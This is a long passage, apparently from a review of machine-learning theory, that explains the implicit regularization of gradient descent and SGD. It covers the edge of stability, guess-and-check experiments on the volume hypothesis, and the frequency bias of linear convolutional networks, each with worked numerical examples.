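The loss x²/2 gives a simple check. Its gradient is x, so a gradient descent step of size 0.1 multiplies x by 0.9. Gradient flow over the same time multiplies x by e^(−0.1), or about 0.9048. The modified loss is x²/2 + 0.025x², whose gradient is 1.05x, so its flow multiplies x by e^(−0.105), or about 0.9003, which is closer to 0.9.

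This loss has only one minimum, so the penalty changes only how fast training reaches it. Barrett and Dherin also studied a model that multiplies its input by the product of two weights, a and b. With a single example whose input and target are both 1, the loss is ½(1 − ab)², and every pair with ab = 1 fits the example exactly. The squared gradient norm is (a² + b²)(1 − ab)², so for a given error the penalty is smaller when a² + b² is smaller.

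Gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant in this model, just as very small steps preserve the balance between the factors of a matrix. A finite step of size h multiplies a² − b² by 1 − h²r², where r is the current error 1 − ab. This usually brings the two weights closer in size. From the starting point (3, 0), gradient flow ends near (3.02, 0.33), where a² + b² is 9.22. Gradient descent with steps of 0.2 ends near (2.87, 0.35), where a² + b² is 8.38.

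The penalty is zero at every exact fit, so it affects the outcome only by changing the path training takes. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Barrett and Dherin found that larger steps led to flatter regions and lower test error. Because larger steps also change the speed of training, Barrett and Dherin tested the penalty separately by adding it to the loss of a CIFAR-10 network, and test accuracy improved.

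### What random batches add

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended the calculation to random batches. They divided the training set into m batches with losses L₁ to L_m, took one step on each, and averaged the result over every possible order of the batches. The average endpoint lies close to the gradient flow of

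L + (h/4)‖∇L‖² + (h/4m) Σ‖∇L_k − ∇L‖²

The last term measures how much the batch gradients differ from the full gradient, so it penalizes weights that different batches would change in different ways. If the training set is much larger than a batch, this term is proportional to h/B, where h is the step size and B is the number of examples per batch. Doubling both should therefore leave it unchanged. In the paper's experiments, different batch sizes did give similar test accuracy at the same h/B, as long as the batches were not too large.

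They tested the penalty on CIFAR-10 with a wide residual network, a convolutional design in which shortcuts carry each block's input past the block. Without the penalty in the loss, the step size that gave the best test accuracy was 1/64, 16 times the step size that gave the best training accuracy. They then added the penalty to the loss, replaced h with a separate coefficient, and trained with a step size of 1/512. The best coefficient was also 1/64. With that coefficient, the same step size gave the best training and test accuracy, so the explicit penalty had replaced much of the effect of the large steps. All these runs used weight decay and data augmentation, so they do not show how well the penalty would work alone.

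Smith and colleagues also separated the effect of the penalty from that of batch noise by replacing each update with n smaller updates on the same batch. This leaves the noise almost unchanged but weakens the penalty, which depends on the size of the individual updates. The best test accuracy fell from 93.5% with ordinary SGD to 88.8% with 16 updates per batch.

The theory behind the formula is weaker than these results suggest. It describes only the average path, and it assumes that m times h is small. With 50,000 images in batches of 32 and steps of 1/64, that product is about 24. Smith and colleagues call the assumption extreme, and the evidence for the penalty in real networks comes mainly from the experiments.

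### Training on the whole dataset at every step

If batch noise matters mainly through this penalty, a network trained without the noise should do as well once the penalty is added to the loss. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*. They trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10 and computed every update from all 50,000 training images. Each row from the third onward adds one change to the row above it.

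| Training method | Updates | Accuracy on held-out images |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full dataset, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer training, new step-size schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Cap on the length of the gradient | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Gradient penalty over blocks of 128 images | 3,000 | 94.70% |
| Doubled step size | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| Penalty over blocks of 32 images | 3,000 | 95.68% |

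The gradient penalty comes from Smith and colleagues' formula. Geiping and colleagues computed it over fixed blocks of images that they never reshuffled, so it added no randomness.

Removing batch noise initially lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points, but most of that drop had little to do with regularization. Both runs went through the data 300 times, so SGD made 390 times as many updates. Training longer and capping the gradient recovered 18 points, and by then the training loss was similar to SGD's. The gradient penalty and the larger steps it made useful account for the other two points. Without the penalty, doubling the step size lowered accuracy slightly, to 93.75%. Adding the penalty to SGD barely changed its accuracy (95.81%), as one would expect if SGD already has the penalty's effect.

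The training images still went through random crops and flips, so Geiping and colleagues removed this last source of randomness by using ten altered copies of each image, made once before training. The full-dataset method then reached 95.11%, against 95.20% for SGD on the same copies. Without altered copies, the full-dataset method reached 89.17%, and SGD tuned for this setting reached 90.07%.

Batch noise is therefore not necessary for good accuracy on CIFAR-10. The experiment does not show that regularization is unnecessary, because it replaces an implicit penalty with an explicit one and keeps weight decay throughout. The type of noise also matters. In the original 300-update setting, adding random noise to the full gradient lowered accuracy to 61.41%, and multiplying the gradient by random noise raised it only to 79.25%.

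### The edge of stability

The formulas so far hold only for fairly small steps. On the loss ½sx², which has curvature s everywhere, a step of size h turns x into (1 − hs)x. If s is greater than 2/h, the multiplier is below −1, and x jumps across the minimum to a point farther away on the other side. When h is 0.1, this limit is 20. At a curvature of 21, the multiplier is −1.1, and the distance from the minimum more than doubles in eight steps.

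With many weights, the same thing happens along any direction whose curvature exceeds 2/h. The sharpness is the largest curvature in any direction, which equals the top eigenvalue of the Hessian.

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured the sharpness while training networks on the full dataset. It rose to 2/h and then hovered at or just above that value, although standard theory guarantees stable training by assuming that the sharpness stays below 2/h. The loss rose and fell from step to step but kept decreasing over longer stretches. They saw this in fully connected and convolutional networks and in a language model, and named it the edge of stability. When they cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through training, the sharpness started rising again and stopped near the new limit of 300, so the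 larger step size had been limiting it.

Steps small enough to avoid the edge of stability are impractical. When Cohen and colleagues followed the gradient flow of a VGG convolutional network on CIFAR-10, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Staying below the stability limit would have required at least 16,622 steps, each with a step size under 0.0009, whereas training with a step size of 0.16 finished in 329 steps. With random batches, the sharpness does not settle at a predictable value, but larger steps and smaller batches still lead to flatter regions.

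The two-weight model shows how training can cross the limit and recover. At (3, 0) its sharpness is about 9.1, above the limit of 8 for steps of 0.25, so training starts out unstable. The error 1 − ab goes from 1 to −1.25, 1.52, −1.32, 1.07, −0.48 and 0.24, and the loss more than doubles before it falls. Each step also shrinks a² − b², most when the error is large. The swings therefore push the weights into a flatter region, and the swings then die out. Training ends near (2.34, 0.43). An exact fit in this model has sharpness a² + b², which is 5.65 at this point. Gradient flow's solution has a sharpness of 9.22, too high for steps of this size to settle there.

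Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, worked out a general version of this mechanism. Suppose the weights swing around an average position w by a distance z along the sharpest direction u. If S is the sharpness, the gradient at the displaced point is approximately

∇L(w) + zSu + ½z²∇S(w)

Because z keeps changing sign, the middle term averages to zero over time. Since z² is never negative, the last term does not cancel, and it pushes the weights toward lower sharpness. On average, the weights move at a velocity proportional to −(∇L + ½σ²∇S), where σ² is the average of z². The value of σ² is the only one that keeps the sharpness from rising above 2/h. The resulting curve, called the central flow, is gradient flow without the part of the motion that would push the sharpness past 2/h.

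The central flow stayed close to the actual weights over long training runs on several kinds of network, while ordinary gradient flow drifted away. It also predicted the size of the swings. Cohen, Damian and colleagues found that Barrett and Dherin's modified loss improves slightly on gradient flow below the edge but fails at the edge, where most of gradient flow's error arises. So at the edge, the step size mainly caps sharpness. The derivation of the central flow is informal and covers only training on the full dataset. Its predictions become less accurate when steps are very large, and they tend to be worse with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers.

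Explicit regularizers can change the limit on sharpness. In *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026) trained a fully connected network with a step size of 0.02, for which the sharpness limit is 100. With enough weight decay, the sharpness settled near 80. In convolutional networks, weight decay mainly damped the oscillations. Low sharpness in a network trained with weight decay is therefore not due to the step size alone.

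### Noise that removes or duplicates neurons

Averaging over the noise hides another of its effects. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) studied weight settings that SGD cannot leave once it reaches them. In one, all the weights into and out of a hidden neuron are zero, as is its bias (a constant added to its input). If the nonlinear function maps zero to zero, as the ReLU does, the neuron outputs zero, so its outgoing weights get no gradient. Its incoming weights get none either, because nothing the neuron computes reaches the network's output. In another, two neurons in the same layer have identical incoming and outgoing weights, so they receive identical gradients from every batch and stay identical. In both cases, a smaller network could compute the same function.

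Noise can draw the weights toward these settings because the noise fades as the weights get closer. Each step then multiplies the remaining distance by a random factor. Suppose the factor is 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Although the average factor is 1.05, one step of each kind multiplies the distance by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so over many steps the distance almost certainly shrinks toward zero.

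For a single weight with such a setting at zero, Chen and colleagues derived the condition for attraction:

L″(0) + ½D″(0) > 0

Here L″(0) is the curvature of the loss, and D is the strength of the noise, which is proportional to h/B. If the noise grows quickly enough with distance, the condition can hold even when L″(0) is negative. The weight then moves toward a point that gradient descent on the full dataset would move away from. This can raise the training loss, so the effect is stronger than a preference among solutions that fit equally well.

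Chen and colleagues report that trained deep networks contain vanished and duplicated neurons. They explain why this helps generalization using a simpler setting, in which one linear network learns from the outputs of another. In that setting, a long early phase of training with large steps strengthens this collapse of neurons and improves later generalization.

However, inactive neurons do not prove that batch noise had an effect. In *Flatland*, Galli, Fox and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on full datasets with very large steps and no batch noise. In the runs they examined closely, at least one layer had more than 95% of its neurons giving outputs near zero. This is not quite the same collapse, because a neuron can have near-zero output without having zero weights. Weight decay can also make neurons vanish, so attributing the effect to noise requires runs that differ only in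 noise.

### Estimating the penalty from a trained network

In the cases above, the penalty came from a calculation. Rudoler and colleagues estimate it from the trained weights instead, using the condition that the gradients of the loss and the penalty cancel. They choose a family of penalties R(w, λ) with unknown strengths λ, hold the p trained weights fixed, and find the strengths that minimize

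(1/p)‖∇R(w, λ) + ∇L(w)‖²

In the earlier example with x + 2y = 5, ridge regression with λ = 1 ends at weights of (0.83, 1.67). There −∇L is also (0.83, 1.67), and the gradient of the penalty is λ times the weights, so the method recovers λ = 1. The same method can be applied to early stopping. After one step from zero, the weights are (0.5, 1) and −∇L is (2.5, 5), which gives λ = 5. The estimate drops to 1.67 after the second step and 0.71 after the third, so early stopping resembles a weaker ridge penalty the longer training runs.

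Rudoler and colleagues first tried the method on deep ReLU networks that they had trained with known penalties on the absolute and squared sizes of the weights. It accurately recovered the strength of medium penalties. Very weak penalties affected the weights too little for this, and strong ones pushed so many weights close to zero that the absolute and squared penalties became hard to distinguish.

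Their early-stopping test used linear regression with ten weights, for which theory gives the exact penalty as a symmetric matrix with 55 separate entries. One trained model gives only ten equations, but ten models trained on different datasets were enough to recover the matrix. They also fitted a simpler penalty with ten entries to a single model. Its entries differed from the theoretical ones, but training with it and without early stopping produced the same weights as early stopping had, so reproducing the weights does not prove that an estimated penalty is correct.

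The method gave a weaker result for dropout. Theory for linear models links dropout to a penalty on squared weights, so Rudoler and colleagues fitted this ridge penalty to MNIST classifiers. In narrow networks, its estimated strength rose sharply at high dropout rates, as the theory suggests. But a single ridge penalty evidently does not capture all of dropout's effect in deep networks. It accounted for only a small share of the squared loss gradient, and networks trained with it instead of dropout did not match the original test performance.

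A second version of the method handles models that fit their data exactly, which leave no loss gradient to match. It compares the weight changes during training with those of gradient flow, and it recovered the h/4 coefficient Barrett and Dherin had derived. Both versions can find only penalties in the family the researcher has chosen, and penalties with similar gradients are hard to separate.

### Whether flat solutions generalize better

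Large steps and small batches both lead to flatter regions, and both often improve test accuracy. One possible explanation, proposed in the 1990s, is that flat solutions generalize better. In a flat region, small errors in the weights have little effect on the loss, so a less precise and therefore shorter description of the weights is enough. Sharpness-aware minimization, a training method designed to find flat regions, has improved test accuracy on many tasks.

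In 2017 Dinh and colleagues objected that sharpness can change when the function does not. In the two-weight model, (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both multiply the input by 1, but the first has a sharpness of 2 and the second a sharpness of about 100. The same can happen in ReLU networks, because multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 multiplies its output by 10, and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 cancels the change. Repeating this can make a network arbitrarily sharp without changing its predictions, so a very sharp network can still generalize well.

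Even if nobody deliberately rescales networks in practice, training can change their sharpness through rescaling alone. In the two-weight model, gradient flow and training with step sizes of 0.2 and 0.25 led to solutions with sharpness 9.22, 8.38 and 5.65, and all three compute the same function. A drop in sharpness is therefore evidence of a better solution only if something rules out rescaling as the cause. Sharpness might still be informative about the networks that training actually finds. Geiping and colleagues note that measures based on flatness looked like the most promising predictors of generalization in a 2019 comparison.

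Galli and colleagues tested what happens when training reaches the flattest regions possible. They used a squared-error loss averaged over the outputs for K classes. Its curvature with respect to each output bias is 2/K whatever the other weights are, so the sharpness can't fall below 2/K, which is 0.2 for ten classes. Their method adjusts the step size throughout training to keep it close to the largest that still allows convergence, and some runs reached the minimum sharpness within the first 100 steps. Those runs then stayed at the accuracy of random guessing. The gradients for the hidden layers had almost vanished, and little besides the output biases was still changing. The loss is very flat around a network that ignores its input, because changing most of the weights doesn't affect the output.

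Keeping the step size below K let training pass through slightly sharper regions, and runs that had failed now reached low training loss and better test accuracy. These experiments, which used only 5,000 training images each, show that minimizing sharpness is a poor goal in itself. Because the failed runs had not fitted their data, the experiments do not test whether the flatter of two networks with the same training loss generalizes better.

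## Replacing gradient descent with random guessing

Training on the whole dataset removes the noise of random batches but still follows the gradient. A more drastic control, called guess and check, removes the gradient too. A researcher draws all of a network's weights at random and repeats this until the network gets every training label right. Nothing in this procedure favors one such network over another, so if the resulting networks classify new examples as well as networks trained by gradient descent, the optimizer can't be what makes networks generalize.

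In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2022) argued that networks found by random guessing do about as well as those trained by gradient descent. They proposed the volume hypothesis, which is that among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well take up far more space than those that don't. If this is right, gradient descent finds networks that generalize well mainly because most of the settings that fit the data do so.

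### A network small enough to count

Take a network with one input x and two hidden neurons:

f(x) = a₁·relu(w₁x) + a₂·relu(w₂x)

If each of the four weights can be −1, 0 or 1, there are 81 settings. Suppose the only training example has input 1 and target 1. Then 14 settings fit it, and they compute three functions. Ten give relu(x), two give x and two give |x|. These functions differ only on negative inputs.

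Guess and check therefore returns relu(x) about 71% of the time, although it never compares the functions. This happens because relu(x) needs only one neuron. The other neuron has no effect if either of its weights is zero, which can happen in five ways. The functions x and |x| need both neurons, with exact values for all four weights.

Whether this preference helps depends on the data. A guess is right about negative inputs 71% of the time when the examples come from relu(x), but only 14% of the time when they come from |x|.

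### Random weights and simple functions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, found a much stronger preference of this kind in a larger network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons and one binary output. Seven binary inputs allow 128 different input patterns, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The researchers drew up to ten billion random weight settings and counted how often each function came up. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(89r), so the most common one came up about 1% of the time. If all functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of 3 × 10⁻³⁹.

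When extrapolated to all the functions, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. The likely functions were all simple, meaning that their lists of 128 outputs compress well. A four-layer convolutional network with random weights showed a similar link between probability and simplicity in the labels it gave to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images.

Complex functions are far more numerous than simple ones, so a bias toward simple functions isn't enough by itself to make a random network likely to be simple. If K is the length of a function's shortest description in bits, the number of functions grows roughly as 2^K. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) found that the probability of each function falls at about the same rate, as 2^(−K), so the two effects nearly cancel and a random network is about as likely to be simple as complex.

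They weakened the bias to test whether this balance matters. In networks that use tanh, a smooth function that levels off at −1 and 1, larger random weights make complex functions more likely. When the weights had a standard deviation of 8 instead of 1, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but this bias was too weak to offset the greater number of complex functions. After training on 64 of the 128 input patterns, these networks made many more errors on simple targets than networks with the stronger bias. Both did badly on very complex targets. Larger initial weights also raised the test error on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

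However, Mingard and colleagues trained these networks with gradients, and larger initial weights also change the path of training, as they do in matrix factorization. To account for this in the seven-input task, they calculated what random sampling should produce, and SGD's results were close. They could not do the same calculation for the image networks, so the higher error there might come partly from the changed path.

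The argument about the spare neuron also has a general form. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, considered data that a small ReLU network of width w and depth d can explain. They proved that a randomly chosen network of width W and depth D that fits n such examples has an error of at most about

wdWD / n

up to logarithmic factors and constants. The small network can be extended to a large one in so many ways that its copies outweigh the fitting networks that generalize badly. Earlier proofs mostly required weights from a fixed set of values, as in the 81-setting example, but this one covers continuous weights. A related bound holds when some of the training labels are wrong.

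For w = 10 and W = 1,000, the product wW is 10,000, far less than the million weights in a single hidden layer of the large network. But the bound is useful only with well over 10,000 examples, and it gets weaker as W grows. It also gives no comparison with gradient descent, which could do better still.

### Guessing with up to 32 training images

Guess and check quickly requires too many guesses to be practical. A classifier that flips a coin for each image gets all 16 two-class labels right about once in 65,000 tries, and all 32 labels right about once in 4.3 billion. Random networks can do better than coin flips, but the number of tries needed still rises steeply with each added image.

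Chiang and colleagues tested random guessing on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 2 to 32 training images. They used LeNet, an early convolutional network, with more than 10,000 weights, and drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. The guessed networks reached test accuracy similar to that of networks trained with SGD.

This similarity holds only among networks with similar training loss. A ReLU network that already gets every label right can lower its loss by scaling up its weights, so Chiang and colleagues first rescaled the weights and then compared networks within narrow ranges of loss. In their slides on the work, they acknowledge that without this grouping SGD would do much better, because most guessed networks have higher losses. This is a large concession because the volume hypothesis is about the typical network that fits the data, and the typical guessed network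 did worse than those trained with SGD.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that SGD's starting weights were a second problem. They sampled 2,000 LeNets by each method, using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When SGD started from weights between −1 and 1, it averaged 83.6% test accuracy, and guessing averaged 82.8%. With a standard initialization, which uses smaller weights, SGD averaged 96.3%. Smaller weights did not improve guessing, because multiplying a layer of this network by a positive number changes the size of the outputs but not the predicted class.

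Large initial weights hurt SGD because they produce large outputs, so the loss and its gradients are close to zero as soon as the network classifies the training images correctly. Training then almost stops, while the boundary between the classes is still close to some of the images. With smaller initial weights, SGD keeps moving the boundary away from these images.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from guessed networks that already fitted all 16 images. Test accuracy rose in almost every case. They used no weight decay or data augmentation, so neither can account for the improvement. SGD's advantage over guessing also doesn't seem to come only from reaching a lower loss. When they stopped SGD after one pass through the data, the networks it trained had normalized losses similar to those of guessed networks, and were still more accurate at the same loss.

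Peleg and Hein found that wider networks did better with SGD, but the accuracy of random guessing stayed about the same, so the benefit of width came from the optimizer. Chiang and colleagues had reported that guessing improves with width, but they had compared networks at equal normalized loss. When Peleg and Hein normalized the loss by how sharply the output changes with the input, the trend reversed. Extra depth lowered the accuracy of guessing and either lowered or did not change that of SGD, which suggests that the effect of depth comes from the architecture.

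### Counting networks instead of finding them

To study larger training sets, researchers need to estimate how many networks fit the data without waiting for a random draw to succeed. In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a method from physics. They treated the weights as particles and estimated the volume of weight space that corresponds to each combination of training loss and test performance. Entropy here is the logarithm of that volume. Their datasets included 250 MNIST images, 2,500 CIFAR-10 images and house prices.

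At low training loss, the most common networks generally performed at least as well as networks trained with SGD, which supports the volume hypothesis. However, their advantage was larger in narrow networks, and in one task it faded by a width of 1,000. The MNIST network was also far less over-parameterized than the networks that made generalization a puzzle. It had 362 weights for 250 images, or about 1.4 per image, while the small Inception network that memorized random labels had 33 per image.

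Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suggested that the conflicting results came from using different amounts of data. They tested this with 30, 300 and 600 training images from all ten classes of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small clothing images. Every weight was either −1 or 1. Their base model had one convolutional layer, two fully connected layers and 75,958 weights, so it had 2^75,958 possible settings.

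They sorted these settings into cells, each defined by the number of training images A and test images Q that a network classifies correctly. The Wang-Landau method estimates g(A, Q), the number of networks in each cell, through a random walk:

1. Start from some network, with g set to 1 for every cell.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights (usually three to nine) and find the new network's cell, (A′, Q′).
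3. Move to the new network with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or always if this ratio is above 1. If the new cell's estimate is ten times as high, the walk moves there one time in ten.
4. Multiply the estimate for the cell where the walk now stands by a factor f, which is about 2.718 at first, and record a visit.
5. Once the walk has visited all the cells about equally often, replace f with its square root, reset the visit counts and continue. Stop when f is almost exactly 1.

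Without step 3, the walk would spend most of its time in the cells with the most networks. Each visit to a cell raises its estimate and makes another visit less likely. The visits even out only when the estimates are proportional to the true numbers of networks. The smaller factors then refine the estimates.

Pakman and colleagues restricted the walk to networks with at most five training errors and a test accuracy within a limited range. Several walkers covered overlapping parts of this range and sometimes exchanged networks. The longest run took 645 hours. Among the networks with no training errors, the counts peaked sharply at one test accuracy, so guess and check would almost always produce a network with that accuracy.

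The table compares these peaks with the average test accuracy (%) of networks trained by gradient methods, using either random batches (SGD) or the full training set at every step.

| Dataset and model | Guessing, 30 images | SGD, 30 images | Full set, 30 images | Guessing, 600 images | SGD, 600 images | Full set, 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 | 55.9 | 58.7 | 75.0 | 81.7 | 88.5 |
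| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 | 46.2 | 55.2 | 72.9 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 | 58.0 | 59.5 | 77.1 | 87.3 | 89.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 | 56.3 | 58.8 | 67.3 | 75.7 | 76.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 | 49.9 | 53.6 | 65.6 | 72.4 | 71.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 | 59.0 | 61.2 | 68.1 | 79.8 | 79.6 |

For the base model on MNIST, SGD's lead over guessing shrank from 27.4 points to 6.7. The lead over guessing also shrank in the other five cases, but for the wider model on Fashion-MNIST at 600 images, it was still 11.7 points with SGD and 11.5 with full-set training.

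Most of the narrowing happened between 30 and 300 images. From 300 to 600, SGD's lead grew slightly in three of the six cases, but by less than the usual variation between training runs. Full-set training beat SGD on MNIST, and its lead over guessing for the base model at 600 images was 13.5 points, twice SGD's. A lead in percentage points also tends to shrink as both methods approach 100%. Gradient descent's advantage grew when measured by errors, with guessed base models making 1.7 times as many mistakes as full-set training at 30 images and 2.2 times as many at 600.

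Dataset size also can't fully explain why the earlier studies disagree. With 250 MNIST images, Yang and colleagues found an advantage for typical networks, while Pakman and colleagues found SGD ahead by 6.5 to 14.9 points with 300. Yang and colleagues used a network with 362 continuous weights, and Pakman and colleagues used networks with at least 75,958 binary weights, so the number or type of weights may matter as much as the number of images.

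Pakman and colleagues acknowledge that binary weights and networks of this size differ from ordinary practice. Their gradient-trained networks used Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight, so the results do not isolate the effect of plain SGD. 600 images is about 1% of the usual MNIST training set, so these experiments cannot show whether the trend continues with more data.

### Opposite effects of width and depth in matrix factorization

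Matrix factorization allows an exact comparison, because theory already describes what gradient descent does there. Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that guess and check gets worse as the factors get wider, and does no better than chance in the limit of infinite width. They also proved that it improves as the number of factors (the depth) grows, recovering the hidden matrix almost perfectly in the limit of infinite depth.

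For example, suppose a hidden 2-by-2 matrix has rank 1 and three of its entries are known to be 1. The fourth must also be 1, since otherwise the rows would not be multiples of each other.

Suppose the guess is a product of two random matrices with k units between them. Each entry of the product is a sum of k random terms. As k grows (with the weights scaled to keep the sums from growing), the entries behave more and more like independent draws from a bell curve centered at zero. In the limit, matching the three known entries, which are close to 1, does not help predict the hidden fourth entry, which is still a random number around zero.

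If k stays fixed and the number of factors grows, the product instead gets close to rank 1. Each random factor stretches some directions more than others, and these differences multiply, so the largest singular value soon becomes much larger than the rest. This happens before we check the product against the data. A guess that fits the three known entries must then have a fourth entry close to 1, unless that entry is very large.

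The width argument assumes independent random weights with mean zero and a fixed number of factors. The depth argument assumes that the hidden matrix has rank 1, no nonlinear function separates the factors, the product's overall size stays bounded, and the measurements are sufficient to distinguish rank-1 matrices from one another. A preference for rank 1 would not help recover a hidden matrix of rank 5 in the same way.

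Alexander and colleagues describe the width result as the first case in which guess and check is provably worse than gradient descent. The result also answers whether the product form alone produces the useful preference for low rank, which the depth-1 control in the earlier matrix experiments left open. In wide, shallow factorizations, gradient descent from small weights is needed too. In very deep factorizations, random weights already favor low rank.

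These theorems do not carry over directly to image classifiers. Peleg and Hein found that depth made guessing worse, and Pakman and colleagues found that guessing improved with width in five of the six comparisons between the base and wider models. Neither finding contradicts the theorems, which concern matrices and limits of infinite size, but the findings show that it is risky to predict the effect of width or depth in one kind of model from its effect in another.

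### The optimizer, the architecture and the data

Results for the MNIST base model give a rough idea of how much the architecture and the optimizer each contribute to accuracy. Choosing evenly among all the functions that fit the training data would give 10% accuracy on new images. With 30 training images, guessing the weights adds 18.5 points, and replacing guessing with SGD adds another 27.4. With 600 images, guessing adds 65 points and the optimizer adds another 6.7, or 13.5 with full-set training. In this model, the optimizer therefore contributes more than the architecture with 30 images, and much less with 600.

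These shares are not fixed. Much of the 65 points comes from the images themselves, since a preference for simple functions doesn't help when the labels are random. The part attributed to the architecture also includes the effect of the random weights' distribution, which changed the results considerably in the tanh networks. The evidence fits well with a distinction drawn by Mingard and colleagues, who use the bias toward simple functions to explain why large networks generalize at all and leave room for the optimizer in explaining why some generalize better than others. However, the optimizer has more than a small effect when there is very little data or the factors are very wide.

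The guessing experiments compare test accuracy, which reveals little about the weights. Peleg and Hein also measured how far images lie from the boundary between classes, but that distance is a property of the function a network computes, not of its weights. The clearest result about the structure of the weights is in Alexander and colleagues' proof about depth, where the product of the guessed factors is nearly rank 1 without any gradient. A low-rank matrix alone is therefore not evidence that gradient descent produced it.

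A network can also compute a simple function while some of its nonzero weights have no effect. In the two-neuron example, ten settings compute relu(x), and in eight of them the inactive neuron has a nonzero weight that doesn't affect the output. Batch noise or weight decay could remove that weight during training, but guess and check has no mechanism for doing so. A guessed network could therefore match a trained one in accuracy without sharing the patterns in its weights. Testing this would require comparing the kernels of guessed and trained networks directly, which these experiments did not do.

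## How convolutional architecture changes which solution is preferred

An architecture can help a network generalize by limiting which functions it can compute. It can also change which of those functions gradient descent reaches. To isolate the second effect, researchers compare networks with different architectures that can compute exactly the same functions.

### Linear networks and the largest margin

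A linear network with one output reduces to a single vector β, called the predictor, with one weight per pixel. Its output for an image x is ⟨x, β⟩, the sum of each pixel times its weight, and the sign of the output gives the class. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) compares two kinds of linear network. The fully connected kind multiplies the image by one matrix after another. The convolutional kind slides kernels as wide as the image across it, wrapping around at the edges, and ends in a fully connected layer. Both can produce every β at any depth.

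They trained both kinds on two classes, labeled 1 and −1, that some linear predictor separates perfectly. The loss is the sum of e^(−y⟨x, β⟩) over the training images, where y is the label. Once β classifies every image correctly, scaling it up always lowers the loss. The weights therefore grow forever, and the important result is the direction in which β settles.

The margin of a predictor is the smallest value of y⟨x, β⟩ over the training images when β has length 1, which is the distance from the class boundary to the closest image. As β grows, the closest images dominate the gradient. If two correctly classified images have outputs of 10 and 12, the closer one has e² (about 7) times as much weight in the gradient. When β doubles in length, the ratio rises to e⁴ (about 55). Training therefore keeps moving the boundary away from the closest images.

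Earlier work had shown that gradient descent applied directly to β converges to the direction with the largest margin. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that fully connected linear networks of any depth converge to the same direction if the loss goes to zero and the weights and gradients each converge in direction. Depth made a large difference in matrix completion, but the results are compatible. A predictor with one output is a matrix with one row, which has only one singular value, so there are no others that could grow faster or slower.

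### Why convolution favors few frequencies

For the convolutional networks, the result depends on the Fourier coefficients of β, which measure how strongly its weights vary at each frequency across the image. For D pixels in a row, the coefficient at frequency k is

β̂[k] = (1/√D) Σ β[p] e^(−2πipk/D)

where the sum runs over the pixels p. The factor 1/√D makes the list of coefficients as long, as a vector, as β itself. Under similar assumptions, Gunasekar and colleagues proved that a convolutional network of depth L tends toward a predictor for which

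(Σ |β̂[k]|^(2/L))^(L/2)

is small, among all those with y⟨x, β⟩ of at least 1 on every training image. The depth counts the final layer, so L = 2 means one convolutional layer. In that case the penalty is the sum of the coefficients' sizes, which favors predictors with few active frequencies, and greater depth strengthens this preference.

The penalty reflects the smallest total of squared weights that can produce a given β. Training with this loss moves toward solutions that reach the required outputs with a small total. Convolution multiplies Fourier coefficients frequency by frequency, so each β̂[k] is a product of L numbers, one per layer. The sum of their squares is smallest when every factor has size |β̂[k]|^(1/L), which gives L|β̂[k]|^(2/L). Summing this over the frequencies gives the penalty, apart from a constant and an outer power that do not affect how solutions rank. A fully connected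 network can pass the whole predictor through each layer as a single direction, so its smallest total is L‖β‖^(2/L), which depends only on the Euclidean length of β.

For a four-pixel image, the predictors (1, 0, 0, 0) and (½, ½, ½, ½) both have length 1. The first has four Fourier coefficients of size ½, which sum to 2, while the second has a single nonzero coefficient of 1. A fully connected network therefore needs the same squared weight to produce either predictor, but a convolutional network of depth 2 needs twice as much for the single-pixel predictor as for the uniform one. The penalty for the single-pixel predictor rises to 4 at depth 3 and 8 at depth 4, while the penalty for the uniform one stays at 1.

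Now suppose the only training image is (3, 1, 1, 1), with label 1. The table shows how large three predictors must be to give an output of 1.

| Direction of the predictor | Length | Sum of Fourier sizes |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| (3, 1, 1, 1) | 0.29 | 0.50 |

The fully connected network ends in the direction (3, 1, 1, 1), which has the smallest length, and the convolutional one of depth 2 ends at (1, 1, 1, 1). Both fit the training image, but they disagree about (2, −1, −1, −1), which the fully connected network puts in class 1 and the convolutional one in class −1. (Pixel values can be negative after the usual step of subtracting their average.)

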